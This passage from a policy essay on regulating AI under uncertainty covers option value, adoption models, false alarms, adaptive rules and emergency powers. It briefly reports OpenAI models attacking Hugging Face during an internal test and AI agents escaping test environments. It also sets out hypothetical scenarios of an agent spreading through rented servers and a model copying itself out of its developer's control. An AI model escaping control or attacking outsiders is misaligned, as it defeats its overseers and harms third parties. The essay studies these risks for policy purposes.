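Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's email in court. A system can also run well for years before its first disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If a shuttle had a one in 25 chance of disaster on each flight, it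 would still complete nine flights safely 69 per cent of the time (0.96⁹).

Five of the 17 people who made the 2024 argument, including Stoica, had business affiliations that the article did not list. Casper and colleagues are right to object to this, though the omission does not show that the argument is wrong. They are a little too confident that process rules are cheap. The largest developers have already promised to do much of what Casper and colleagues propose, but an independent risk assessment could be a serious expense for a small company.

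### Precaution where harm is permanent

Supporters of the *precautionary principle* would sometimes also impose substantive rules while the evidence is incomplete. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, which Thierer quotes, calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Read broadly, this could justify stopping almost any technology, because people can always imagine some harm from it. Stopping a technology can also do harm.

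A narrower argument for acting early applies to irreversible harm. A regulator that wrongly delays the publication of a model's weights can allow it later, but it cannot undo a publication that it wrongly allowed. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticizes some scientists, as well as businesses, for requiring very strong evidence before they accept that something is harmful. That standard is reasonable for deciding what to publish in a journal, but a regulator also has to consider the harm that could result from missing a real danger.

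### What is waiting worth?

Suppose a company wants to release a model that would earn society 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 0.1 chance of being harmful. If it is, releasing it causes an irreversible loss of 200, and the company withdraws it after the first period.

If the regulator allows the release now, society earns 10 in the first period and, on average, 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the second. The expected loss is 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the release is worth

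10 + 9 − 20 = −1

If the regulator waits one period and learns, without any loss, whether the model is harmful, it can block a harmful model and allow a harmless one. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

If the regulator learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same risk with only one period of earnings left (10 − 20 = −10). It would then refuse the release, so waiting is worth 0.

Monitoring might catch the harm early and limit the loss to 50. Releasing the model now would then be worth 10 + 9 − 5 = 14, which is better than waiting. The table adds a loss of 150.

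| | Loss of 200 | Loss of 150 | Loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −1 | 4 | 14 |
| Wait and learn the answer | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With a loss of 150, a regulator choosing only between releasing the model now and never releasing it would release it, because 4 is more than 0. But waiting for the information is worth 9. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about building on wild land. They assumed that building would destroy the land permanently and that people would later learn more about its value. A planner who ignores that later knowledge will build too readily, even if the planner is not averse to risk. The value of keeping the choice open is a kind of *option value*.

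Both ways of avoiding the loss can fail. If monitoring limits the loss to 50 with probability *q*, and the loss is otherwise 200, releasing the model now is worth 15*q* − 1. That is better than waiting for free information only if monitoring works more than two-thirds of the time. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue, so *q* has to include the chance that somebody acts on the alert.

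The regulator may also learn nothing by waiting. With a loss of 150, waiting is better than releasing now only if the regulator has more than a 44 per cent chance of learning the answer (9*r* > 4, where *r* is that chance). A pause with no tests or reporting would probably give it a smaller chance than that. This supports the case for process rules, which make the regulator more likely to learn something while it waits.

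### Does time teach, or does use?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) extends the reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some industries cannot switch back. The crucial assumption is that people learn about the danger over time, at the same rate however many industries have switched, so each year without a disaster makes one seem slightly less likely.

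Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology are then stuck with it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

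Adoption should take almost 60 years if the technology adds 1.8 points to growth. A more capable technology should be adopted more slowly, despite its larger benefits, because the model assumes that it does proportionally more damage when it goes wrong. When growth is fast, the benefits lost to a short delay are also small compared with those still to come.

Companies would adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve the outcome by temporarily barring the technology from the industries where it is most dangerous and letting the others choose freely.

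The timescale is hard to take literally. The 20 per cent figure roughly doubles a survey estimate of existential risk from AI to allow for lesser disasters, and Acemoglu and Lensman say such numbers are hugely uncertain. They also acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its two-period model, people discover AI's harms only by using it, and more use makes discovery more likely. If they can also stop using it, society should often adopt AI quickly, even when the immediate risks appear to outweigh the benefits.

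For example, suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 each period, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful and also does 40 of damage each period. Using it for one period is worth 10 − 12 = −2 on average. Full use also reveals whether it is harmful, and the 70 per cent chance of being able to continue safely for another period adds 0.7 × 10 = 7. Trying it is therefore worth −2 + 7 = 5.

Gans gets a more cautious result if adoption is irreversible. Suppose the chance of harm is 20 per cent and whatever share of the economy adopts AI in the first period has to keep it in the second. The best share is then two-thirds, which is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for full adoption and 2 for no adoption in the first period. With a limited rollout, people still learn something about the risk, and less of the economy is locked in if AI turns out to be harmful.

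Schools are a good test of the two assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools once pupils and teachers depend on them, even if the models harm learning. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists disruption to education among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. Both claims seem right, which suggests trying the models in some schools first and comparing the results with those from other schools. Neither laboratory tests nor waiting could replace this comparison.

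### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it down again. The company knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does and is more inclined to take risks, perhaps because it keeps much of the profit while other people suffer much of the harm.

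The regulator does not know what the company may have learned, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case. They find that this rule is a cap on the technology's scale that changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. The company may scale up more slowly than the cap allows.

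This works because the company is more eager to go ahead than the regulator. If it holds back below the cap, it must have a reason, such as bad news or the hope of learning more, and a more cautious regulator would want to hold back too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the moving cap is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace with a better one. This property is useful because commitments may not last, as Anthropic's promise to pause showed.

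In an earlier model, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) lets a company experiment freely up to a fixed limit. A tax without that limit would not give the same protection, because a company that has seen no disaster can become slightly more optimistic at every step, just enough to continue. If the harm is rare and extreme, the company can continue until the damage is enormous.

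These results depend on the regulator being able to measure a technology's scale and enforce a cap on it. The dispute over perplexity suggests that nobody has a good measure for frontier AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and have taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face, though that attack did little damage. The good outcome is only weak evidence against the letter. In the example with a loss of 200, releasing the model turns out well nine times out of ten but is still a mistake on average.

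### Do imagined harms crowd out present ones?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised speculative ethics in a 2007 article about nanotechnology. He objected that people first say that *if* a technology becomes possible, it will have alarming consequences, then demand action on those consequences as though the technology were already possible. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce ethical concern on imaginary problems when real ones needed it. Similarly, prof serious worries that a "performance of concern" about AI is displacing work on its actual effects.

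An if-then commitment answers part of this criticism because it takes effect only if its condition is met, though people still have to spend time writing it and running the tests.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. These readers became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Officials may find it harder to attend to both, because they have fixed budgets and limited staff. Preparations for Brexit interrupted the work of Britain's pandemic board, and AI policymakers largely overlooked emotional dependence on chatbots while they discussed weapons and disinformation. Neither case proves that one subject displaced the other, but a regulator would be wise to give present harms their own staff.

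### Do early rules protect big companies?

Critics of early regulation often warn that it helps established firms. A rule that costs every developer $2 million a year takes 20 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of $10 million, but 0.02 per cent from one with sales of $10 billion. Large companies can also afford to influence the details of the rules. In the worst case this leads to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

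Legislators can reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them, as California does from its strictest duties. Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, and it can also take the form of delay. Tobacco companies gained from both a weak early warning label and years of demands for more research. Incumbents may want a rule or no rule, so a regulator has to look at what each company would gain from each proposal.

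Relying on the courts can also discourage innovation. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it appeared that product liability might be extended. Thierer and Stoica prefer remedies such as liability to restrictions in advance, but in this case the prospect of greater liability seems to have discouraged inventors.

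Nuclear power is the usual example of excessive caution. Even *Radical Optionality* grants that calls to prevent speculative AI risks look a lot like past demands to regulate nuclear energy, which arguably deprived the world of much cheap, clean electricity. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, dispute this account of the American case. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, power companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Safety rules probably also made the plants more expensive, so it is hard to say how much regulation contributed to the decline.

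### How common are false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner mainly examine how often governments have regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. They searched the literature on health and the environment, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected danger was absent.

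Only four of the 88 cases counted as false alarms that had led to regulation. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed, as with long-term mobile phone use. In most of the remaining cases, governments had never regulated, critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the remedy had created a risk of its own. The supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism was a false alarm, but it did not count because health authorities had kept recommending the vaccine.

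The four accepted cases were all American:

- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- The Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

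The swine flu case shows how a false alarm can become expensive and harmful. In January 1976 a new strain made soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the influenza of 1918, so the fear was reasonable. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before the programme ended. The epidemic never came, and the vaccinations led to some deaths.

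One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never really discussed the idea. Some officials thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill, which was a serious objection. But the government could at least have produced the vaccine, organised the clinics and postponed only the injections, which it could not undo.

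Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. Their 88 cases cannot support this, because they are a list of complaints rather than a sample of precautionary rules. Most came from a handful of books and articles, several of them by critics of regulation. The low count of false alarms would be strong evidence against these critics if they had picked the clearest examples of overreaction. But they may have picked famous disputes, in which an industry contested evidence of a real hazard, and missed many small, forgotten rules against harmless things.

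The false-alarm rate also depends on how it is defined. The four false alarms make up 4.5 per cent of all 88 cases, but about 12 per cent if only they and the roughly 29 real risks are counted. The four do not include the early rules on recombinant DNA, which now look mostly like a false alarm. To estimate how often precaution is mistaken, researchers would have to take a random sample of precautionary rules, including obscure ones, and find out whether each suspected danger turned out to be real. They would also need to add up the harm done by mistaken rules, since one unnecessary mass vaccination can do more harm than many unnecessary labels.

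Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first published this analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), long before current AI models, and it covered only risks to health and the environment. Most of the cases it examined did not hold up as false alarms, so people should check a supposed false alarm before citing it.

### What the sides disagree about

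Most of these writers would accept more monitoring and incident reporting. They disagree mainly about whether people can undo a harm, whether they can learn about it without widespread use of the AI system, and how quickly a regulator can respond. The answers vary greatly between AI decisions.

| Decision | Can people undo the harm? | Does learning require wide use? | How quickly can someone stop it? |
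|---|---|---|---|
| Offering pupils an AI tutor | Partly, unless schools come to depend on it | Yes, though a trial in some schools would help | The company can switch it off at once, but the harm may take years to notice |
| Publishing the weights of a model with expert knowledge of viruses | No | Mostly not, because testers can study it first | Nobody can |
| Testing a model's hacking ability inside a company | Often, but not if it steals data | No | The company can stop in minutes, and a regulator can step in only if it knows |

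Thierer's approach suits the tutor fairly well, and precaution suits the published weights. Many arguments about AI regulation make no progress because one side is thinking of cases like the tutor and the other is thinking of cases like the published weights.

People can investigate the first two disagreements by running trials and studying how systems fail. The third depends partly on what legislators do beforehand. The Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models within days because it already had a power it could use. Anyone who wants regulators to wait for observed harm has especially good reason to give them emergency powers in advance, with clear conditions for starting and ending their use. The observatory proposal includes a way to take this kind of fast action. Thierer relies more on recalls and on courts, which are usually slow.

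Regulators also need to be able to remove rules quickly. Officials could relax the recombinant DNA guidelines fairly quickly because they did not need a new law. If legislators give an early AI rule an expiry date, officials have to produce evidence to keep it, and a mistaken rule does less damage. The regulated companies would then have a reason to stall until the rule expires, so it should also require them to give officials the data they need to review it.

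## How can regulation cope with failures nobody described?

Even a careful list of possible AI failures will be incomplete. Most policymakers, for example, didn't list emotional dependence on chatbots until it had harmed people. Regulators can still prepare for unlisted failures by making their rules easy to change and by agreeing with companies and other agencies on how they will work together in an emergency, whatever the cause.

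### Rules that officials expect to change

*Adaptive regulation* means writing rules with planned monitoring, review and revision. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends it as the default for emerging technologies. Regulators know little about these technologies at first, and the technologies keep changing and could have extreme outcomes, good or bad.

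Companies and users may also get around the rules or campaign against them. A developer facing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, might stop training just below it and improve the model some other way. The paper therefore advises regulators to plan for coping with harm as well as preventing it. It also treats rules, like technologies, as having both benefits and risks, so regulators need to monitor the effects of their own rules.

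The simplest adaptive tool is a *scheduled review*, in which a law requires officials to re-examine a rule by a certain date. It takes few resources, but officials can skip the review or do it and change nothing. AI may also change too much between reviews. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than a thousandfold in four years, the interval the EU's AI Act sets for its main reviews. An extra review would make sense whenever a serious incident or a surprising test result occurs.

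An *expiry date* puts more pressure on officials, because the rule ends unless somebody renews it. But a useful rule may end by accident. In July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that made high-risk chemical plants guard against terrorists. One senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed.

Legislators can also let an agency change a threshold. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Congress can put a basic definition in a law and let an agency issue and update a more technical one. Thresholds based on computing power need updating because training methods improve. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach the same capability, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ within three and a half years to keep covering equally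 capable models. The drawbacks are that a developer planning next year's training run can't be sure which rules will apply to it, and that companies will lobby the agency.

*Supervised trials*, such as the regulatory sandboxes in the EU's AI Act, let regulators learn before they write a general rule. The trials take a lot of staff time and are poor at revealing rare failures. If a failure has a one in 1,000 chance of happening at any one company in a year, a year-long trial with 50 companies has only about a 5 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

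Legislators can write a broad principle instead of detailed rules. A duty to keep models from affecting outsiders during testing would have covered both the attack on Hugging Face and the flooding of a Ruby software registry, although no law had described either incident. But companies cannot always tell what a principle requires, and may find out only when a regulator or court decides they have broken it. Small firms will find this hardest because they have fewer lawyers. A sensible compromise is to pair the principle with a few specific practices that regulators will normally accept as compliance.

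All these tools need capable officials. *How do we regulate AI when the future is a moving target?* objects that adaptive regulation assumes regulators have the expertise and political will to adjust rules in real time, although governments are often slow and subject to lobbying. This is a strong objection to relying on adaptive rules alone, but it applies at least as much to fixed rules, because an agency that cannot manage a scheduled review is unlikely to get a legislature to update an outdated law.

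### Testing a policy against many futures

Regulators also have to choose an initial policy before anyone agrees on the probabilities. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that when people plan around a single forecast, they tend either to argue endlessly about the assumptions or to agree on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

*Robust decision making* starts from the candidate policies instead. Analysts use a computer model to estimate how each one would do in hundreds of possible futures. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which a policy does badly, change the policy to fix that weakness, and test it again. They aim for a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

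One common measure is *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a particular future than the best available policy would have done. The invented example below has three policies and three futures, and each figure is the net benefit to society.

| Policy | Mild future (85%) | Gradual harm (10%) | Sudden disaster (5%) | Expected value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting only | 100 | 40 | −200 | 79 | 210 |
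| Reporting, plus limits that officials can tighten | 85 | 60 | −20 | 77 | 30 |
| A licence for every frontier model | 50 | 45 | 10 | 47.5 | 50 |

In a sudden disaster, for instance, the licence yields the best result, 10, and reporting alone yields −200, so the regret for reporting alone is 210.

Reporting alone has the highest expected value, but only by a small margin. If the chance of a disaster is 6 per cent and the chance of a mild future is 84 per cent, the adjustable limits have a slightly higher expected value. No forecaster can reliably tell a 5 per cent chance of an AI disaster from a 6 per cent chance. The adjustable limits have a much smaller worst regret, and that comparison doesn't depend on these probabilities.

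This doesn't prove that adjustable limits are the right policy for AI, since different invented figures could favour either of the others. Analysts have often used robust decision making for problems such as water supply, where they have good models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI will affect society. Judging policies by their worst regret can also give one far-fetched future too much influence, so somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

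The method is still useful for failures nobody has described, because analysts can define a future without a detailed story, by how fast the harm grows, how long it stays hidden and whether people can reverse it. For example, if a policy fails whenever the harm doubles in under a month, regulators have found a weakness without guessing whether the harm will come from fraud, a computer worm or something new.

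### Kolt's five principles

The legal scholar Noam Kolt borrows Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term "black swan" for failures that are hard to predict, do enormous damage and seem obvious afterwards. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) proposes five principles for regulating AI with such events in mind. Under these principles, regulators would try to anticipate large-scale harm, use a varied portfolio of measures, make sure the measures still work as AI spreads, experiment with new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

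The most useful idea for undescribed failures is probably Kolt's portfolio of measures that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past three safeguards, and each misses it 10 per cent of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, all three miss it once in 1,000 times. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a weakness that defeats all three, such as monitoring software built on the same model, the overall failure rate rises to about 5.1 per cent. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely lower that rate.

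Kolt also wants measures to cover every stage of AI development and every kind of company involved, including chip makers and cloud providers. In 2024 he complained that policymakers focused on released models and neglected research and development, and that no incident database covered that stage. Two years later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Kolt had not predicted the attack, but following his general advice to cover every stage would have helped regulators learn of the danger.

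His portfolio also includes several regulators. One idea he finds compelling is a "regulatory market", in which governments set the goals and private auditing firms compete to check whether AI companies meet them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, points out that auditors who compete for AI companies' business might do so by being lenient. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top grades. A government could reduce this risk by choosing each company's auditor and paying the auditors from a common fund.

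Kolt worries that human oversight of AI decisions, which many proposals rely on, won't scale. If a system makes a million decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 10,000 full-time staff. Kolt wants regulators to invest in automated auditing. This seems unavoidable, but an auditing tool may share the weaknesses of the systems it checks, which would undermine the portfolio.

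He suggests experimenting with payments to people who find dangerous flaws in AI systems. Officials could randomly assign different rewards to different groups, see which rewards produce the best reports, and plant a few flaws to find out whether anyone catches them. These experiments could improve how regulators look for problems, but they would reveal little about how to handle a catastrophe, because nobody can ethically stage one.

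The fifth principle is the hardest to apply. Kolt draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a bad guide to public policy but can be reasonable when nobody can estimate the probabilities and the worst case is terrible. A regulator following maximin would choose the licence, whose worst result in the table above is 10. Compared with adjustable limits, the licence scores 30 higher in a disaster, but 35 lower in a mild future and 15 lower in one with gradual harm. Kolt asks only for more weight on the worst cases, which is easier to defend than strict maximin, but he doesn't say how much more.

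### Filing the response beforehand

Company safety policies mostly describe how to prevent a disaster. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, worries more about what happens when prevention fails, because companies and agencies may then be discussing their plans with each other for the first time.

In one invented case, an AI agent escapes and spreads through rented servers. Its developer plans to ask the cloud provider to suspend the accounts. The provider plans to wait for a court order. The government agency plans to seek an order once the developer supplies technical evidence, which the developer can't collect without access to the provider's servers. Each plan looks reasonable to the people who wrote it, but together they leave each organization waiting for another to act.

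Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to expose such problems early. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan in a standard form, saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps, suggest changes and run exercises. It could publish the scenarios but restrict access to sensitive plans.

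Some of the scenarios cut across the usual risk categories. In one, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how serious this is. In another, long contact with AI models causes psychological harm in vulnerable groups.

To support the case for sharing plans, Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. When people did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha thinks AI companies are in a similar position because none of them knows exactly where the danger begins, so each has less reason to expect the others to act. Published thresholds do not solve this if companies do not say what they will do after crossing one.

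A company might file an impressive plan it does not intend to follow. Mengesha suggests linking good plans to benefits such as lighter regulation or government contracts, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act on their own trigger. The bond could backfire by giving companies a reason to choose triggers that will almost never be met. The panel would therefore need to set some of the triggers itself, or at least reject the weakest ones.

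People write the registry's scenarios, so it cannot cover a failure nobody foresaw. It can still help with one, because much of the preparation for other failures carries over. A cloud provider that has practised suspending a dangerous customer within an hour can do so whatever the customer's AI agent is doing, and officials will already know whom to call. Britain's pandemic planners were preparing for influenza, so they left mass contact tracing out of their exercises and lost some of this benefit.

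Mengesha acknowledges that the scenarios might be too narrow or too numerous, and that filed plans could create false confidence. Companies might try to shrink the list of threats, while agencies might try to expand it to gain power. A small registry would help find out how serious these problems are, and would need only some scenarios, a reviewing body, regular exercises and a few organisations willing to take part.

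### Can current rules change course?

Many supporters of AI safety rules deliberately asked for little at first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he runs, and others focused on measures that would keep options open and allow a fast response later. Some of these measures are now law, but most of the stronger ones are still proposals.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | How officials could change course |
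|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | A state department recommends new definitions every year, and the legislature decides. |
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties still to come | The Commission can change the computing threshold and add some high-risk uses. |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Certified outside organisations and registered auditors assess models. |
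| California's November recommendations | Not law | The state would set standards, order emergency shutdowns and limit AI that builds its own successors. |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | An official could raise thresholds, and the Commerce Secretary could issue temporary emergency orders. |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published in November | The government could stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. |
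| Amodei's November plan | A company leader's proposal | The government could block risky training and slow the use of AI in AI research. |

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider every year, starting by January 2027, whether the law's main definitions are out of date. The department can only recommend changes. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final version gives companies more certainty, but legislators have to pass a new law each time they want to correct a definition.

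Singer and colleagues also defend SB 53's flexibility in letting companies design their own safety practices. Companies disclose the evidence for these practices, and the government checks what they say. The practices can then change as fast as the technology, but companies can also weaken them, provided they explain why, as with Anthropic's policy on pausing.

The European Commission has more power to adjust the AI Act by itself. It can change the computing threshold, and it can apply the stricter rules to a particular model that falls below it. It can also add new high-risk uses, but only within areas the Act already lists, such as education and employment. A companion chatbot does not fit easily into any of those areas, so the Commission would probably need a new law to classify one as high-risk. When the Act was still a draft, Kolt called this updating process cumbersome and brittle.

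Legislators can also loosen a law that is easy to change. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes civil society groups' fears that European politicians would weaken the AI Act under American pressure. The article responds that regulation always reflects political shifts, which is true but won't reassure anyone who thinks the protections are already weak.

### The proposals of November 2026

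California's new proposals began with an executive order that Governor Newsom signed in September, after AI agents had escaped from test environments. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived the "kill switch" from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would have the state, instead of each company, set minimum safety standards, and would require independent testing during training, development and use.

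The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents these measures as updates that will let the state move as quickly as the technology. The legislature has not passed them. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on legislation. CSIS found that by June 2026, the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones resembling companies' existing practice had become law. Incidents since then may have improved the chances of stronger rules.

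Anthropic's chief executive asked Congress for national rules the same month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would let the government block risky training, and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily and already hosts outside evaluators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the response outside Anthropic as chilly.

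Amodei and California want limits on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. Lorica, who is generally wary of new AI rules, asks what such a limit would prohibit. A programmer might use an AI agent to speed up one part of a training process, or the agent might run the experiments and choose the best results itself. Leading companies already use AI for much of their research, so a vague ban could cover almost everything or almost nothing. Legislators could have an agency define the term and update the definition, but they would still have to say what danger the limit is meant to prevent.

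### Emergency powers without a clear trigger

An emergency power is the most direct way to deal with a failure that no rule anticipated, but it is also the easiest to write badly. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a commercial website, notes that neither California's recommendations nor the outline of the SAFE AI Act specifies what evidence would justify a shutdown. The recommendations refer to an "emergency" and the outline to a "serious and immediate danger". These phrases would give an official very little guidance on how to respond to a confusing alert.

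The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, is much more precise. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model, including one used only inside a company, if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

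A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The Secretary would have to state in each order what the company must do to get it lifted. The company could challenge the order at an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in court.

These provisions would have fixed much of what went wrong in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export rules to restrict Anthropic's models without publishing the order. The bill would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe.

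The more precisely legislators define an emergency, the more likely an unexpected one is to fall outside the definition. The FRONTIER Act counts only incidents in which a model gives certain help with weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. If thousands of AI purchasing agents, all working as their owners intended, bought up the same medicine and caused a deadly shortage, the harm might be large enough but would not clearly fit any of these descriptions. The Act also requires a single incident, which would exclude harm that builds up across many users.

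Legislators could reduce this problem by defining an emergency in terms of its consequences, whatever the mechanism. The Secretary might have to show that serious harm is likely within weeks, that the model is contributing to it and that ordinary powers would be too slow. Because this definition gives the Secretary more discretion, an order based on an unlisted mechanism could expire after 14 days. Officials would then have time to investigate but could not keep a company closed on a vague theory.

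The bill is less flexible about which companies it covers. It would let an official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. This could be a serious weakness if developers keep learning to build capable models with less computing power.

Regulators will also need staff to use any of these powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July version of the bill on this point. According to the Bureau of AI, an updated version would add an Office of AI Security and penalties connected with near misses.

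### What if officials abuse the power?

Flexible powers are useful only if the officials who hold them act reasonably. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI policy relies too heavily on the good faith of whoever runs the executive branch, and that it should be more like an aircraft that can still land after an engine fails. The article accuses the Department of Defense of retaliating against Anthropic, in part by trying to label it a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An administration willing to do that could also use a vague emergency power against a company it disliked.

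The informal system that grew up in 2026 drew complaints of this kind. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, says the president took control of the release of powerful models without explicit authority from Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical details of the government's testing should be classified, but argues that the government should still say publicly which capabilities bring a model under the system, how strong the evidence must be and how officials decide.

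Officials can also abuse a power by refusing to use it. An article in Asterisk supports a bill that would protect AI company employees who report dangers, even if nobody has broken a law yet. If the Department of Labor did not decide a whistleblower's case within 180 days, the employee could go to a federal court, so a hostile department could delay the case but not block it. The article also proposes giving Congress its own technical advisers again, which it had from 1972 to 1995, and providing technical help to state attorneys general.

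These measures have drawbacks. Asterisk concedes that dividing authority can delay a good government as well as a bad one, and that some states will write poor rules. The delay matters most in an emergency, when waiting for several institutions to agree could defeat the purpose of having the power.

The robust decision making example can include this danger as a fourth future, in which AI causes little harm but the government uses its powers to punish critics. Incident reporting alone would be worth 100 in that future. If unchecked adjustable limits were worth −130, their worst regret would rise from 30 to 230, above the 210 for reporting alone, which would become the safer choice. If short expiry dates and court review limited the damage so that the adjustable limits were worth 20, their worst regret would be only 80. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why safeguards against abuse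 can determine whether an emergency power is worth having.

A reasonable design would let one official restrict a model for a few days on modest evidence, then require stronger evidence and the agreement of a court or another independent body to extend the restriction. The FRONTIER Act partly does this. It would also require outside verification organisations to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, so an official who did nothing would at least have received a formal warning.

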